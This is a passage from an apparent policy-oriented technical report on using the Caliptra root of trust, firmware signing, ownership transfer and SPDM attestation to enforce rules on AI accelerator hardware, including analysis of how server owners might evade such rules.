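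Version 2.0 added subsystem mode, in which Caliptra becomes the root of trust for the whole chip. The design now includes a second small processor, the Manufacturer Control Unit (MCU), which runs the chipmaker's own management firmware. It also includes standard circuits that control the fuses and the chip's life cycle. A chipmaker that wants to use the Caliptra trademark for its subsystem must include these main parts unchanged.

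The chip receives its first firmware by "streaming boot". Instead of the chip reading the firmware from its own flash, the BMC or a similar device sends it over a simple connection called I3C:

1. Caliptra's read-only start-up code signals that it is ready.
2. The BMC sends Caliptra's firmware in pieces of up to 256 bytes. The start-up code checks the signatures, records a measurement and starts the firmware.
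3. The BMC sends a signed manifest of the firmware that the chip may run. Caliptra checks its signature.
4. The BMC sends the MCU's firmware. Caliptra writes it to memory that the MCU can't yet use, hashes it, and compares the hash with the manifest.
5. If they match, Caliptra sets a "go" signal and the MCU starts.
6. The MCU fetches the rest of the chip's firmware and asks Caliptra to authorise each image.

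The MCU can't run its firmware before step 5, because until then the hardware lets only Caliptra access the part of memory that holds it. A wrong image therefore stops the boot, whereas in passive mode it might only result in an unfamiliar hash in a report.

Streaming boot also lets the chip recover from a corrupt image. Caliptra reports the failure over the same connection, and a working BMC can send a good copy. For later updates, Caliptra checks the new image, withdraws the "go" signal while the MCU resets, then loads the image and sets the signal again.

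The BMC doesn't have to be trustworthy for the signature checks to work. A compromised BMC can keep a chip from starting by sending nothing, but it can't get Caliptra to accept an image with an invalid signature. To block old signed versions of its own firmware, Caliptra compares a version number in the image with a counter in the fuses and refuses anything lower. A chipmaker or owner can permanently switch this check off, for example where a platform root of trust such as Cerberus handles old versions. (The manifest has a minimum version number of its own.)

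### Whether Caliptra can enforce a rule

Suppose a regulator requires every AI accelerator to run firmware that logs its use, and an owner loads a version without the logging. In passive mode, an uncompromised host chip measures the firmware, Caliptra signs an accurate report, and the accelerator runs at full speed unless the chipmaker's secure boot stops it. Enforcement then depends on someone reading the report and being able to act on it. In subsystem mode, Caliptra can withhold its "go" signal because the firmware isn't in the manifest, and a suitably built accelerator won't run it.

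This works only if the manifest excludes the version without logging, which depends on the vendor and owner keys that approve firmware. The chipmaker also has to make important parts of the chip depend on the "go" signal. The standard design specifies how to do this for the MCU's own memory, but CHIPS Alliance only makes recommendations for the rest of the chip. A chipmaker might wire the signal so that the accelerator's main processors physically can't start without it, or might let the MCU's firmware read Caliptra's result and start them. In the second case, a bug in that firmware could bypass the check.

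OSV's *CVE-2026-11835* (2026) describes a flaw in versions 2.1.0 and 2.1.1 of Caliptra's read-only code that could let attestation keep reporting the originally verified image after the MCU has been compromised.

Versions 2.0 and 2.1 support both modes, so knowing that a chip "contains Caliptra 2.1" isn't enough to tell whether Caliptra can block the chip's firmware. If regulators want a rule that depends on blocking, they would have to require subsystem mode and specify which processors the "go" signal must control. Either mode could satisfy a rule that depends only on reports, provided the regulator is willing to trust the host chip's start-up code.

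### Versions and unfinished text

| Version | Modes | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Passive | Identity, measurement and attestation |
| 1.1 | Passive | Faster signature hardware |
| 1.2 | Passive | Checks against a signed firmware list |
| 2.0 | Passive or subsystem | Streaming boot and recovery, ML-DSA signatures |
| 2.1 | Passive or subsystem | ML-KEM key exchange, L.O.C.K. |

The 1.0 specification dates from March 2024 and the 2.0 specification from July 2025. CHIPS Alliance (2025) announced the 2.1 release of the circuit design on 15 October 2025.

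The written specification for 2.1 is less mature than the circuit design. The online text is labeled "Revision 2.1, Version 0.1" and has several notes marked "FIXME", an open question about whether to support decryption at one point in the boot, and a table of fuses that its editors say needs updating for 2.0. Some of these notes also appear in the published 2.0 specification, which describes the field entropy as four 8-byte slots in one place and two 16-byte slots in another, though both total 32 bytes. These are small problems for an engineer with access to the code, but someone drafting a legal requirement would do better to cite a particular release of the design and firmware than "the Caliptra 2.1 specification".

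### Signatures that resist quantum computers

Caliptra 1.0 identified itself with elliptic-curve signatures, which a sufficiently large quantum computer could forge. This is a particular problem because nobody can renew a chip's IDevID identity, and a server chip may stay in use for years. An attacker who worked out the IDevID private key from the public key could impersonate the chip from then on.

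Caliptra 2.0 adds ML-DSA, a signature method that the US government has standardised to resist attacks by quantum computers. Each certificate in the chain carries both an ML-DSA signature and an elliptic-curve one, so a forger would have to break both methods, as long as the verifier checks both. An ML-DSA signature takes up 4,627 bytes, compared with 96 for an elliptic-curve signature.

For firmware, chipmakers can pair the elliptic-curve signature with ML-DSA or with an older quantum-resistant method called LMS. An LMS key can sign only a limited number of times. With Caliptra's settings, the limit is 32,768 signatures per key, and a vendor can have up to 32 keys. That is plenty for firmware releases, but LMS would be a poor choice for a device that signs a new report every few seconds.

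Version 2.1 adds ML-KEM, which lets two parties agree on an encryption key without exposing it to a future quantum computer. CHIPS Alliance presents this as a defence against attackers who record encrypted traffic now and hope to decrypt it later.

### L.O.C.K. and storage keys

L.O.C.K. stands for Layered Open-source Cryptographic Key-management. Microsoft developed it with Google and the drive makers Samsung, Kioxia and Solidigm for drives that encrypt everything they store. Caliptra holds the secrets from which it recovers the drive's encryption key, and passes the key to the encryption hardware without letting firmware read it. The owner can make the data unreadable by destroying secrets needed to recover the key, and the drive can attest that this has happened.

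L.O.C.K. does not fully protect the key. Caliptra's firmware briefly handles the key in encrypted form, and malicious firmware that obtained this encrypted key could load the real key into the drive without any of the other required secrets. After Caliptra delivers the key, the drive maker has to protect it. L.O.C.K. could help protect model weights on a stolen or discarded drive, but it has little to do with how anyone uses an AI chip.

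### What the threat model includes

CHIPS Alliance assumes that a physical attacker has unrestricted access to the chip's connectors, interfaces and ports. Non-invasive attacks are in scope, such as disturbing the power supply at a critical moment so that the processor skips a check (a "glitch"), or inferring a key from tiny changes in power use. The online 2.1 text also covers attacks with sound, radio waves, heat above 100°C and liquid nitrogen.

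Invasive attacks, which involve opening the package or removing layers of the chip, are out of scope. The online tables exclude attacks that require removing the package lid.

A product may not resist every attack that is in scope. Caliptra must include countermeasures against glitches and power analysis, but the threat model describes such measures as a "strong recommendation", and chipmakers decide which defences to build into the physical layout. Invasive attacks are out of scope, but CHIPS Alliance still wants chipmakers to shield the fuses so well that anyone who reads the device secret has to ruin the chip.

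The assumptions about software are stricter. The hardware must protect the most valuable secrets even if an attacker controls all the changeable code in the chip, including Caliptra's own firmware.

### Why physical access defeats some defences

According to the specification, a reasonably skilled attacker with physical access can bypass detection by a separate root-of-trust chip, for instance with a device spliced into the flash wires, as in the attack on Cerberus described earlier.

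An integrated root of trust closes that gap, provided the chip runs the same copy of the firmware it measured. An attacker would then have to tamper with circuits inside the package to falsify the measurement.

CHIPS Alliance left update and recovery out of the Caliptra core because, it says, a physical attacker can trivially defeat both, wherever the designer puts them. The specification doesn't explain this at length, but the reason is fairly clear. A damaged chip needs a good image from outside, and someone with access to the board can cut the connection, corrupt each new copy or remove the power. Subsystem mode now provides update and recovery, which remain useful against remote attackers and accidents.

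An owner who wants to evade a rule can use the same physical access to stop a Caliptra chip from receiving an update the rule requires. A regulator could therefore enforce the rule more reliably by treating missing reports and outdated firmware as violations in themselves than by trying to push updates to an unwilling owner's machines.

If every accelerator has to report, an owner may gain little by destroying one to read its fuses and steal its identity. The owner could then produce false reports, but only for an accelerator that no longer works, so the theft is useful mainly if the owner has an unregistered accelerator to use in its place. An attack that extracts the secret and leaves the chip working would be much worse, because the accelerator could then run any firmware while another computer signed its reports. CHIPS Alliance gives the highest priority to preventing this kind of extraction,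 because the thief could impersonate the chip without anyone noticing.

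## Signing keys and ownership: who can change the firmware

A root of trust enforces the choices of whoever holds its keys. Caliptra rejects any image with a missing or invalid signature, including well-written logging firmware. The firmware an accelerator can run therefore depends on who can sign it and who can change the list of signers.

### Two signatures on one image

Caliptra's firmware carries signatures from the chip's vendor and from its current owner. The vendor's signature shows that the firmware is genuine, and the owner's shows that the owner authorised it. According to CHIPS Alliance's 2.1 specification, the read-only start-up code makes these checks at a cold boot:

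1. It hashes the vendor's list of keys in the image and compares the result with a value that the factory burned into the fuses.
2. It does the same for the owner's keys, if the chip supplies a stored hash for them.
3. It confirms that the fuses don't mark the chosen vendor keys as revoked.
4. It verifies both signatures, then the hashes of the firmware itself.
5. It compares the firmware's security version number with a counter in the fuses.

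An owner can't switch off the vendor check on a production chip. The owner check is looser. If the stored hash is blank, Caliptra accepts whichever owner key arrives with the image, so anyone with a copy of vendor-signed firmware can add an owner signature of their own. Once an owner's hash is in the fuses, Caliptra accepts only images that this owner has signed. (The hash covers a list of keys, so the owner can rotate between them.)

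Caliptra reads the owner's hash from a register rather than directly from the fuses. CHIPS Alliance says the rest of the chip fills in that register, so the check relies on the chip's own start-up code to copy the right value.

The owner's key also affects attestation, whether or not the fuse is set. Caliptra hashes the key's hash together with the vendor's key hash, the debug state and whether the owner's hash is in the fuses, and puts the result in a field of the first-stage certificate. A verifier can't read the owner's identity from that field, so it needs the expected values to compute the combined hash itself and compare.

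### Approving code, reading reports and unlocking chips

Whoever holds the signing keys can approve code. Reading a report requires no secret key, because a verifier checks it against the vendor's certificate. A regulator could therefore read reports without gaining any power over the firmware, though it would still need the owner's software to relay the messages.

Permission to debug a chip is also controlled separately. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* describes a life cycle that moves only forward, from raw silicon through testing and manufacturing to production. Password-like tokens control several of the transitions. Once a chip is in production, anyone who wants to debug it must sign a request with a key whose hash the factory burned into the chip. There can be up to eight of these keys, each with different privileges.

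A chip in debug mode has already erased its secrets, so it can't sign as a production device. Returning to normal requires a cold boot, which also resets the measurement registers, so a later verifier may find no evidence of the debugging session.

One transition, from any state to "Scrap", needs no token. In "Scrap", the chip destroys the secrets in its fuses. This could permanently stop a verifier from getting the device's reports, but it doesn't help anyone forge them.

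### One server from factory to resale

Suppose a chipmaker builds an accelerator with Caliptra in subsystem mode, and a cloud company later installs it in a server. At the factory, the chipmaker burns the hashes of its firmware and debugging keys into the chip and certifies the chip's permanent identity, the IDevID. A verifier can then establish who made the chip and which vendor keys it accepts, but no owner has claimed the chip yet.

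The reference design has 16 slots for sets of vendor keys, so the chipmaker can prepare replacements. The start-up code normally locks the slot it selects and every higher-numbered slot. However, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Manufacturer Control Unit (MCU) Firmware and SDK* warns that later firmware can still change the lock register, so the chipmaker has to trust that firmware not to corrupt the key hashes.

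After the first sale, the cloud company can leave the owner's key hash blank, fix it permanently in the fuses, or install its key by the transfer method described below. CHIPS Alliance's documents differ on who burns the permanent hash. The 2.1 specification lets the owner burn it in the field, while the *Provisioning Guide* lists it among the factory's tasks. If the factory burns it, the buyer would have to give the chipmaker its key hash in advance. Once the key is in place, a verifier that has a copy of the key can confirm that the chip belongs to the company.

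The chipmaker later releases new firmware and signs it. The cloud company tests the release, adds its own signature and installs it. Neither company transfers its signing keys, and a verifier receives a new firmware hash with the same vendor and owner. If the cloud company declined to sign, the accelerator would keep running the old version.

Each firmware image may contain validity dates for the certificates that Caliptra issues. The specification gives the owner's dates precedence over the chipmaker's, so the chipmaker can't easily force an update by letting the old version's certificates expire.

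If a company sells a server with the hash of its key permanently in the fuses, the buyer can run only firmware that the seller has signed. CHIPS Alliance's *Device Ownership Transfer* gives this as the reason to make ownership transferable, since the alternatives are an expensive return to the manufacturer or early retirement of working hardware. If the key is removable, the seller can remove it and the buyer can install another. A verifier then sees a new owner key under the same IDevID, so a regulator could follow an accelerator through a sale as long as the buyer also submits reports.

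### Used field-entropy slots

The buyer may also want a fresh LDevID, the identity that depends on random data an owner burns in. The 2.1 specification provides two 16-byte slots for this data. Each request to burn data fills the first empty slot, or fails if both are full.

Fuses can't be cleared, so a second-hand buyer can't reuse slots the seller has filled. The seller might have filled one slot when the server arrived and the other after a suspected key leak. CHIPS Alliance doesn't generally expect second-hand buyers to be able to program all the slots, or even any of them, and designed the feature mainly for buyers of new parts.

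A chip with full field entropy slots still works, but the buyer has to use the existing LDevID. The seller shouldn't know the secret behind it, because the chip is supposed to mix the seller's input with its own random number. The greater risk is that someone read the fuses before the sale or during a repair, and the buyer can't add new field entropy to guard against this. Caliptra also has no general way to revoke an LDevID certificate, so an owner has to keep a list of the certificates it accepts or revoke a certificate authority further up the chain.

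### How ownership transfer works

Hillier and Zhang of NVIDIA wrote the OCP's specification for device ownership transfer. It gives each owner a code authentication key for approving firmware and a locking authorisation key for approving changes to the code authentication key. Microsoft lists "ownership transfer for owner-endorsed code integrity" among Caliptra 2.1's functions.

The owner's signature is an extra layer on top of the vendor's, where the vendor requires one. A device is always in one of four states:

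| State | Owner's signature needed? | After a power cycle | How to leave the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninitialised | No | No change | Install an owner key, or disable |
| Volatile | Yes | Owner key disappears | Cut the power, or lock the key |
| Locked | Yes | Owner key remains | Owner's locking key, or vendor override |
| Disabled | No | Remains disabled | Owner's locking key, or vendor override |

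The disabled state suits an owner who is content with the vendor's signature but wants to stop anyone else from claiming the device. Caliptra's implementation differs slightly from the table. If the fuses contain a permanent owner hash, Caliptra falls back on it in every state except locked.

To sell a locked device, the owner asks it for a challenge, signs the challenge offline with the locking key and sends back the signature. The device then erases the locking key and moves the code key to temporary storage, where it stays until the next power cycle. The seller can do this without knowing who the buyer is, and the buyer doesn't need the seller's approval.

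This is convenient, but it lets the first person to reach an unclaimed device claim it. An attacker could do so while the device is in transit or through a compromised BMC, then lock in their own keys and shut out the real owner. Hillier and Zhang accept this risk and rely on attestation and vendor recovery to deal with it.

OpenTitan is an open-source design for root-of-trust chips. Its *Ownership Transfer* document requires either the chip's creator or its current owner to endorse a new owner's keys. In an older copy of the document, the creator or a previous owner can also restrict where the endorsed keys work, and a later transfer can't revoke those restrictions.

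Caliptra doesn't need secure storage for the ownership record, which sits in ordinary flash. Instead, it derives a key from a secret unique to the chip and from the number $n$ of transfer fuses that it has burned. In outline,

$$K_n = \mathrm{KDF}(\text{chip secret},\ n), \qquad t = \mathrm{HMAC}(K_n,\ \text{ownership record})$$

where KDF is a key-derivation function and $t$ is stored with the record. An even $n$ means that the device is unlocked, and an odd $n$ means that it is locked or disabled. Suppose the first owner locks a new device, which takes $n$ from 0 to 1, and later unlocks it, which takes $n$ to 2. When the buyer locks it again, $n$ becomes 3. The seller can't regain control by copying the old record back into flash, because its tag was made with $K_1$ and the chip now checks records with $K_3$.

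The fuses eventually run out. CHIPS Alliance's *Integrator's Guide* recommends at least 64, enough for 32 cycles of locking and unlocking, and the reference design has 256. Replacing the owner's code key while the device stays locked also uses two fuses, according to CHIPS Alliance's *MCU Firmware Format*. A device with no fuses left can only use volatile ownership, in which a trusted component such as the platform root of trust must supply the owner's key after every power cycle.

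### Blocking old versions

Caliptra's security version number is separate from the ordinary release number. A chipmaker might ship releases 5, 6 and 7 with security version 3, then raise it to 4 in release 8, which fixes a serious vulnerability. Once the fuse counter reaches 4, the chip permanently rejects releases 5, 6 and 7, even though their signatures are valid. Until then, an owner can go back to release 7 if release 8 causes trouble. CHIPS Alliance calls this flexibility critical for very large cloud companies. The counter must support at least 64 steps, and chipmakers should use them sparingly.

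Hillier and Zhang instead treat the minimum version as a setting that belongs to the owner. When ownership changes, the minimum resets to the vendor's baseline so that each owner can set its own policy. A fuse counter can't decrease, so a device that follows this rule has to store the owner's minimum somewhere else.

Only the permanent counter is much use to a regulator who wants to block an old firmware version. The owner could get around the owner-set minimum version by releasing the device, claiming it again with a lower minimum and running the old firmware.

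### When someone loses or steals a key

A thief who copies the vendor's firmware-signing keys can sign as both vendor and owner on a chip without a fixed owner key. If the cloud company has claimed the chip by fixing its owner key, the thief also needs the company's signing key. Caliptra 2.0 and later pair two signature methods, so the thief needs a vendor key for each.

The risk to a regulator is greater if the cloud company itself gets the stolen keys, because it already has the owner's keys. It can then write its own firmware and sign it with both sets. Nothing on the chip would stop that firmware from running, but attestation still offers some protection because the verifier won't recognise the firmware's hash.

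To recover from a compromised key, the chipmaker signs a new release with another key from the same set. Once the release has started, it burns a fuse that revokes the old key. If the whole set is compromised, the chip has to switch to a different slot, which also requires changing a hardware pin setting. According to CHIPS Alliance, developers are still working on the part of the MCU's firmware that performs these revocations.

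Each chip accepts the stolen key until it installs the new release, and an owner who wants to exploit the key can withhold that release. A verifier can reject such chips because the certificate includes the position of the vendor key in use.

A lost key is easier to deal with than a stolen one. The chipmaker can sign with another key in the set, and its chips would be left without updates only if it lost every usable key. An owner who loses the code key can use the locking key to replace it. If the locking key is gone too, the vendor can override the lock, which returns the device to the uninitialised state.

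CHIPS Alliance's *DOT I3C Recovery Protocol* describes how to recover a Caliptra chip whose ownership record is missing or corrupt. The BMC can first try to restore a backup of the record. Otherwise, the chip issues a random challenge, the vendor signs it, and the chip burns a fuse and writes an empty record. This vendor override is optional. A vendor can leave out the recovery key, and Hillier and Zhang let vendors offer owners a way to disable the override. An owner who disables it and then loses the locking key may end up with an inoperable device.

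### Cerberus and the AST1060

Whoever signs Cerberus's manifests decides which firmware it accepts, because Cerberus does not check the firmware maker's own signature. In Azure, Microsoft owns the servers and presumably also controls the manifests, so no outside party would have to approve the firmware that Cerberus accepts.

The holder of the manifest key can also bypass the protection against old versions by issuing a new manifest that lists old firmware. Caliptra's fuse counter would block that firmware even if the owner had signed it.

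The company that sets up Aspeed's AST1060, the platform root of trust on some control cards, burns a key for the chip's own firmware into one-time-programmable memory. This company is usually the card's maker or a large customer. The firmware then checks the BMC and host images, typically against manifests signed with further keys. One party can hold all of these keys. If that party is the server's owner, the AST1060 protects the owner from outsiders but doesn't restrict which firmware the owner can install.

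### Whose approval an owner can't avoid

The chipmaker is the one outside party whose approval Caliptra can require against the owner's wishes. The owner can't remove the chipmaker's keys from the fuses or run Caliptra firmware that the chipmaker hasn't signed. In subsystem mode, the signed manifest can extend this control to the accelerator's other firmware. OpenTitan can require the creator's endorsement when a chip changes owners, but only if the current owner doesn't endorse the new keys instead.

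None of these designs has a separate role for a third party such as a regulator. Hillier and Zhang come closest by discussing an arrangement in which a tenant, a customer who rents the machine, holds the code key and the owner keeps the locking key. They also consider a third signature for the tenant, but leave it out of the current version. For now, a regulator would have to require the chipmaker not to sign firmware that breaks the rules.

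That gives the regulator a veto over new firmware, but it doesn't force an owner to install anything. Versions that the chipmaker has already signed keep working until someone revokes the key that signed them or raises the counter on each chip.

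## Attestation: how a remote party checks a whole server

Old signed firmware can keep running, so a regulator needs reports from the devices themselves to know what a server is running. But each report covers only one device, and a verifier outside the server can't reach most of the devices directly.

### One root of trust per device and one for the server

In the OCP's model, the platform root of trust collects and checks a signed report from each device's own root of trust. Depending on the result, it admits the device, restricts it, tries to repair it or shuts it out.

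The model has only two levels, so the platform root of trust needs a separate report from every device. A storage controller may sit between a drive and the platform root of trust, but it relays the drive's messages without attesting to the drive itself (Palmer, *Attestation of System Components v1.1*, 2023).

The Open Compute Project's draft overview describes three ways to collect the reports:

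- In pre-boot attestation, the platform root of trust holds the other devices in reset until it has checked their reports. The devices must be able to answer before their main data connection starts. Palmer recommends that they can describe their capabilities within 15 seconds of receiving power.
- In post-boot attestation, the devices start normally and the platform root of trust collects their reports afterwards. This suits devices that can't answer while in reset, but a device with bad firmware may run for a while first.
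- In on-demand attestation, the BMC forwards a remote verifier's queries to each device and returns the signed answers. Nothing inside the server has to judge them.

A regulator has to trust less of the owner's equipment with on-demand attestation than with pre-boot or post-boot attestation, because the verifier sees each device's own signature. With the other two methods, the verifier may receive only a summary from the platform root of trust. In the OCP's draft, the step from the server to an outside verifier is out of scope.

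### One SPDM exchange

Inside the server, the standard way to request a report is SPDM. The messages follow DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025). (DMTF is an industry association that writes standards for managing computers.) If a control card wants to check an accelerator, the exchange goes roughly like this:

1. The card asks which versions of SPDM the accelerator supports and picks one that they share.
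2. The two exchange lists of their capabilities, such as signing measurements, and agree on hash and signature algorithms.
3. The card asks for hashes of the accelerator's certificate chains. It fetches any chain that it hasn't already checked and follows the signatures up to the chipmaker's root certificate.
4. The card sends a challenge containing a nonce, a random number that it uses only once. The accelerator returns a signature that covers the nonce.
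5. The card sends a new nonce and asks for measurements. The accelerator signs the measurements together with the nonce.

The two devices can also agree on temporary keys and encrypt later messages.

An impostor with a copy of a genuine accelerator's certificate fails the challenge, because it doesn't have the private key. SPDM makes the challenge optional, but Palmer requires OCP devices to support it.

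In outline, the accelerator's signature on its measurements is

$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}(k,\; H(T \,\|\, n \,\|\, m))$$

where $k$ is its private key, $T$ is a record of the negotiation, $n$ is the nonce and $m$ is the measurements. Anyone who alters one of these in transit invalidates the signature. Because this includes $T$, an attacker can't secretly push the two devices onto a weaker algorithm.

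As in the Cerberus protocol, the nonce shows that the signature is fresh, but a fresh signature could still cover old measurements. Palmer's rules for SPDM therefore require devices to return fresh measurements every time. If a device resets or otherwise changes state, it must notify the platform, and the two must repeat the whole process.

Reports can easily be stale when one component collects them for another. If the control card chose the accelerator's nonce an hour ago, a new nonce from the remote verifier proves only that the card's own signature is recent. The card could avoid this by deriving each device's nonce from the verifier's, which would let the verifier check that every report was signed after it issued its nonce.

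### Carrying messages over slow buses

SPDM messages usually travel over a server's management buses, which are much slower than the links accelerators use to exchange training data and can work before those links start. The Management Component Transport Protocol (MCTP) gives each device on these buses an address, splits long messages into packets and routes them from one bus to another. According to DMTF (2025), MCTP can run over I2C and SMBus (simple two-wire buses), the newer I3C, USB, and PCIe (the main connection for expansion cards).

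A basic MCTP packet carries up to 64 bytes of a message. An elliptic-curve signature needs two packets, while an ML-DSA signature needs 73. At 400 kilobits per second, a common I2C speed, the larger signature takes a little over a tenth of a second to send. A certificate chain contains several signatures, so the card can save time by skipping chains it has already checked.

MCTP doesn't protect the messages it carries. Anyone who controls a device along the route can read unencrypted packets or drop them, so the verifier relies on SPDM's signatures. SPDM can also run through a mailbox in a PCIe device, according to slides from the Linux Plumbers Conference's *SPDM BoF* (2022). This lets the server's operating system query the device without going through the BMC.

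### From an accelerator to a remote verifier

For example, to check one accelerator, a remote verifier picks a nonce and sends it in a request to the BMC on the control card through Redfish, DMTF's web-style interface for managing servers. The BMC looks up the accelerator's MCTP address and sends the accelerator an SPDM request with the nonce. The accelerator's root of trust signs the nonce and measurements, and the report returns by the same route. The verifier checks the signature, certificate chain, nonce and measurements.

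NVIDIA's *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish* documents this combination of protocols for BlueField, a network card with its own processor and BMC. Google's data centers work similarly. Google's *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines* (2024) describes the BMC as unprivileged for this purpose because it only transports measurements that other components have signed.

A dishonest control card can still interfere, with varying success:

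| Action by the control card | What a remote verifier sees |
|---|---|
| Drops the request or the report | No report |
| Delays the report | A late report, which it can reject |
| Changes a hash in the report | An invalid signature |
| Sends an old report | The wrong nonce |
| Omits an accelerator from its list of devices | Nothing wrong, unless the verifier has its own list |
| Forwards the request to a genuine accelerator elsewhere | A valid signature and nonce, possibly with an unexpected identity |
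| Signs a summary saying that every device passed | A valid summary, which may be false |

If the card contains the platform root of trust, it may also be able to stop an accelerator from working by keeping it in reset. The card can sign false statements with its own key, but it can't forge the accelerator's signature without the accelerator's private key.

Google gives a machine the short-lived credentials it needs for production jobs only after the machine passes a check, and it sends machines that fail to an automated repair system. This shows that a company can check a very large fleet this way, but Google is checking its own machines for faults and intruders. A regulator doesn't control the job scheduler, so it would need some other consequence for a server that fails.

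### Where the expected hashes come from

A verifier compares the measurements in a report with the measurements it expects, called reference values. According to OpenPRoT's *Attestation*, the reference values that OpenPRoT's firmware uses come from the OpenPRoT project, hardware vendors and the companies that integrate the platform.

The emerging format for reference values is the Concise Reference Integrity Manifest (CoRIM), a draft standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). A CoRIM file is a signed list of components and their expected measurements. Reports in the OCP's format use the same structure and can include a link to the relevant file. The verifier downloads the file and checks the publisher's signature, because an attacker could otherwise supply a file that lists malicious firmware as approved. It then compares the measurements component by component and confirms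 that each security version number is high enough.

Chipmakers are adapting the format to their products. The draft *Intel Profile for Remote Attestation* (Beaney, Deshpande and colleagues, November 2025) extends CoRIM and related standards for Intel devices.

Palmer requires measurements to include everything that affects a device's security but to exclude information that changes often, so that harmless changes don't alter the hash and stop it from matching the published value.

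If nobody has published a reference value, the verifier can establish only that a genuine device is running unidentified firmware. It can reject the device, ask the vendor for the hash, or accept the device on first use and watch for later changes. Palmer lists acceptance on first use among the common methods, but it would work poorly for a regulator because an owner could install non-compliant firmware before the first check.

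Some cloud companies maintain their own BMC firmware, so the server's owner may be the only source of the expected hash. A regulator that accepts the owner's value learns only that the server is running the firmware the owner intended. To find out whether that firmware follows a rule, someone would have to review the source code and confirm that it produces firmware with the same hash.

Google says most attestation failures in its fleet come from bugs in software rollouts, so a mismatch isn't necessarily evidence of evasion. A regulator should probably expect many false alarms, especially just after an update.

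### The specifications in 2025 and 2026

Palmer's document is the OCP's specification for attestation inside a server. Version 1.1, begun in June 2023, adds detailed requirements for SPDM. The text has since moved to GitHub, where it was still under revision in January 2026. OpenPRoT's *SPDM* requires implementations to align with version 1.1 of the OCP specification and sets SPDM 1.2 as the baseline.

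The Open Compute Project's *OCP Profile for IETF Entity Attestation Token*, now at version 1.0, standardises the attestation report. Every report must contain a nonce, the device's debug status, an identifier for the format, and the measurements. It can also include an accumulated "journey" measurement, which suits the kind of history Caliptra keeps.

SPDM 1.4 added support for quantum-resistant cryptography in 2025. That December, DMTF released an authorization specification that lets a device check whether a requester has permission to use a protected function. In February 2026, the standards bodies ISO and IEC published the *Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* as ISO/IEC 25706. An international standard is probably easier to cite in a law than a document that is changing on GitHub.

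Products may take a while to catch up. Version 3.8 of DMTF's open-source SPDM code, released in July 2025, conformed only to SPDM versions up to 1.3. The OCP's report format still requires an elliptic-curve signature, and the OCP plans a separate profile for ML-DSA. A report in the current format from a Caliptra 2.0 chip would therefore not be quantum-resistant, even though the chip's certificates are.

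### Ten devices in one server

Consider a server, number 17, with one host board, one control card and eight accelerators. The verifier has this list:

| Position | Device identity | Expected firmware |
|---|---|---|
| Host board | H17 | 2.1 |
| Control card | C17 | 3.4 |
| Accelerator slots 1–8 | A1–A8 | 6 |

The verifier sends a nonce to each of ten devices and receives a report from each. The signatures are valid, the certificates chain to approved manufacturers, and the firmware hashes match the reference values. This establishes that all ten devices are genuine and loaded the expected firmware.

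Suppose the owner then moves A7 and A8 to an unregistered server and replaces them with A21 and A22, which are the same model and run the same firmware. A verifier that checks only makers and hashes still receives ten good reports. To detect the change, it has to compare the identities in the certificates with its list for server 17. Google does this with a signed policy for each machine, which specifies the unique identity and physical position of every root of trust.

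Even matching identities don't prove that the devices are in the same server. The owner could leave slots 7 and 8 empty, install A7 and A8 in another server, and program server 17's control card to forward the verifier's requests to them. The reports would still have the right identities, fresh nonces and valid signatures. Checking them against Google's policy alone wouldn't expose the swap, because the device positions in the policy come from Google's records of how it assembled and repaired the machine.

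A strict deadline wouldn't help much. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so the distance to a neighbouring building adds only a few microseconds. The owner could easily hide that delay within the time it takes to sign a report and send it over a slow bus.

Better evidence could come from the platform root of trust, assuming it is on the control card. The card could query the other nine devices over the server's internal wires, using nonces derived from the verifier's nonce $n$, and sign the whole collection:

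$$S = \mathrm{Sign}(k_P,\; n \,\|\, r_1 \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, r_9)$$

Here $k_P$ is the card's private key, and $r_1$ to $r_9$ are the original reports from the host board and accelerators. The verifier can check every report itself, and it also has the card's signed statement that all nine arrived over local connections.

That statement is only as reliable as the card's firmware and the wiring. An owner who can change the firmware, or splice a relay into a management bus, can still make a distant accelerator appear local. Pairing the card with its host board can help detect a substituted card, but it doesn't prove where the accelerators are. A regulator that needs to know which accelerators work together would have to inspect some servers or find separate evidence, such as the fast links between accelerators.

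### Location, workload and devices that never report

Attestation doesn't show where a server is. A certificate identifies a chip, and the OCP's report format has no standard field for location. The format allows up to five private fields, so a chipmaker could add one for location, but the verifier would need a reason to trust its value.

The chipmaker's certificate doesn't name the server's owner either. An IETF draft would address this for some Intel-based servers with a separate signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named company. The verifier would have to trust the signer to keep that statement up to date.

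A bigger gap for AI rules is that the measurements don't show the workload. An accelerator with the same firmware and settings could train a new model on Monday and answer users' questions with an old one on Tuesday, and its measurements would be identical. The OCP's format has optional fields for the time since the last start and the number of starts, but these reveal little about what the accelerator computed, and the OCP says verifiers typically can't confirm the optional fields.

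Attestation can also miss an attack on firmware that is already running. Lagar-Cavilla lists runtime attacks and bugs in firmware or hardware as outside the OCP's threat model. OpenPRoT assumes that the read-only code in a root of trust has no vulnerabilities, which wasn't true of Caliptra 2.1.0 and 2.1.1.

Palmer wants the platform to list every security-relevant device, including those that can't attest, but the owner's equipment compiles that list. The platform's policy determines whether to admit a device that can't attest, and Palmer warns that a programmable device may impersonate one whose firmware can't change.

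An accelerator in an unregistered server won't appear on any list that a regulator receives. The regulator would notice that it is missing only if it knew that the accelerator existed, most likely from the chipmaker's sales records. The regulator could then ask the last known buyer to produce a report from that accelerator.

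## DC-SCM: management and security on a replaceable card

In a server that follows the OCP's DC-SCM standard, the BMC that relays attestation reports sits on a removable card, usually beside the platform root of trust. The card plugs into the host processor module (HPM), the OCP's name for the main board with the processors and memory. The connector between them is the Datacenter Secure Control Interface (DC-SCI).

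The card can update, reset and power off the main board, so it seems like a convenient place to enforce a rule on AI hardware. Cards share a connector, but the standard doesn't specify enough to make every card work in every server. If it did, a regulator could specify one card for the whole industry.

### What moves to the card

Cloudflare and Lenovo published the design of their card, Project Argus, in detail. Nguyen, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Project Argus DC-SCM 2.0*, describe these main parts:

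- The BMC is an Aspeed AST2600 with 1 GB of memory and 128 MB of flash for its firmware.
- The platform root of trust is an Aspeed AST1060.
- A Lattice MachXO3D handles control signals, buttons and lights. This is a programmable logic chip, whose circuits engineers set by loading a configuration file.
- Flash chips hold the host's boot firmware.
- The TPM has its own small module, which a tamper-proof screw holds in place.

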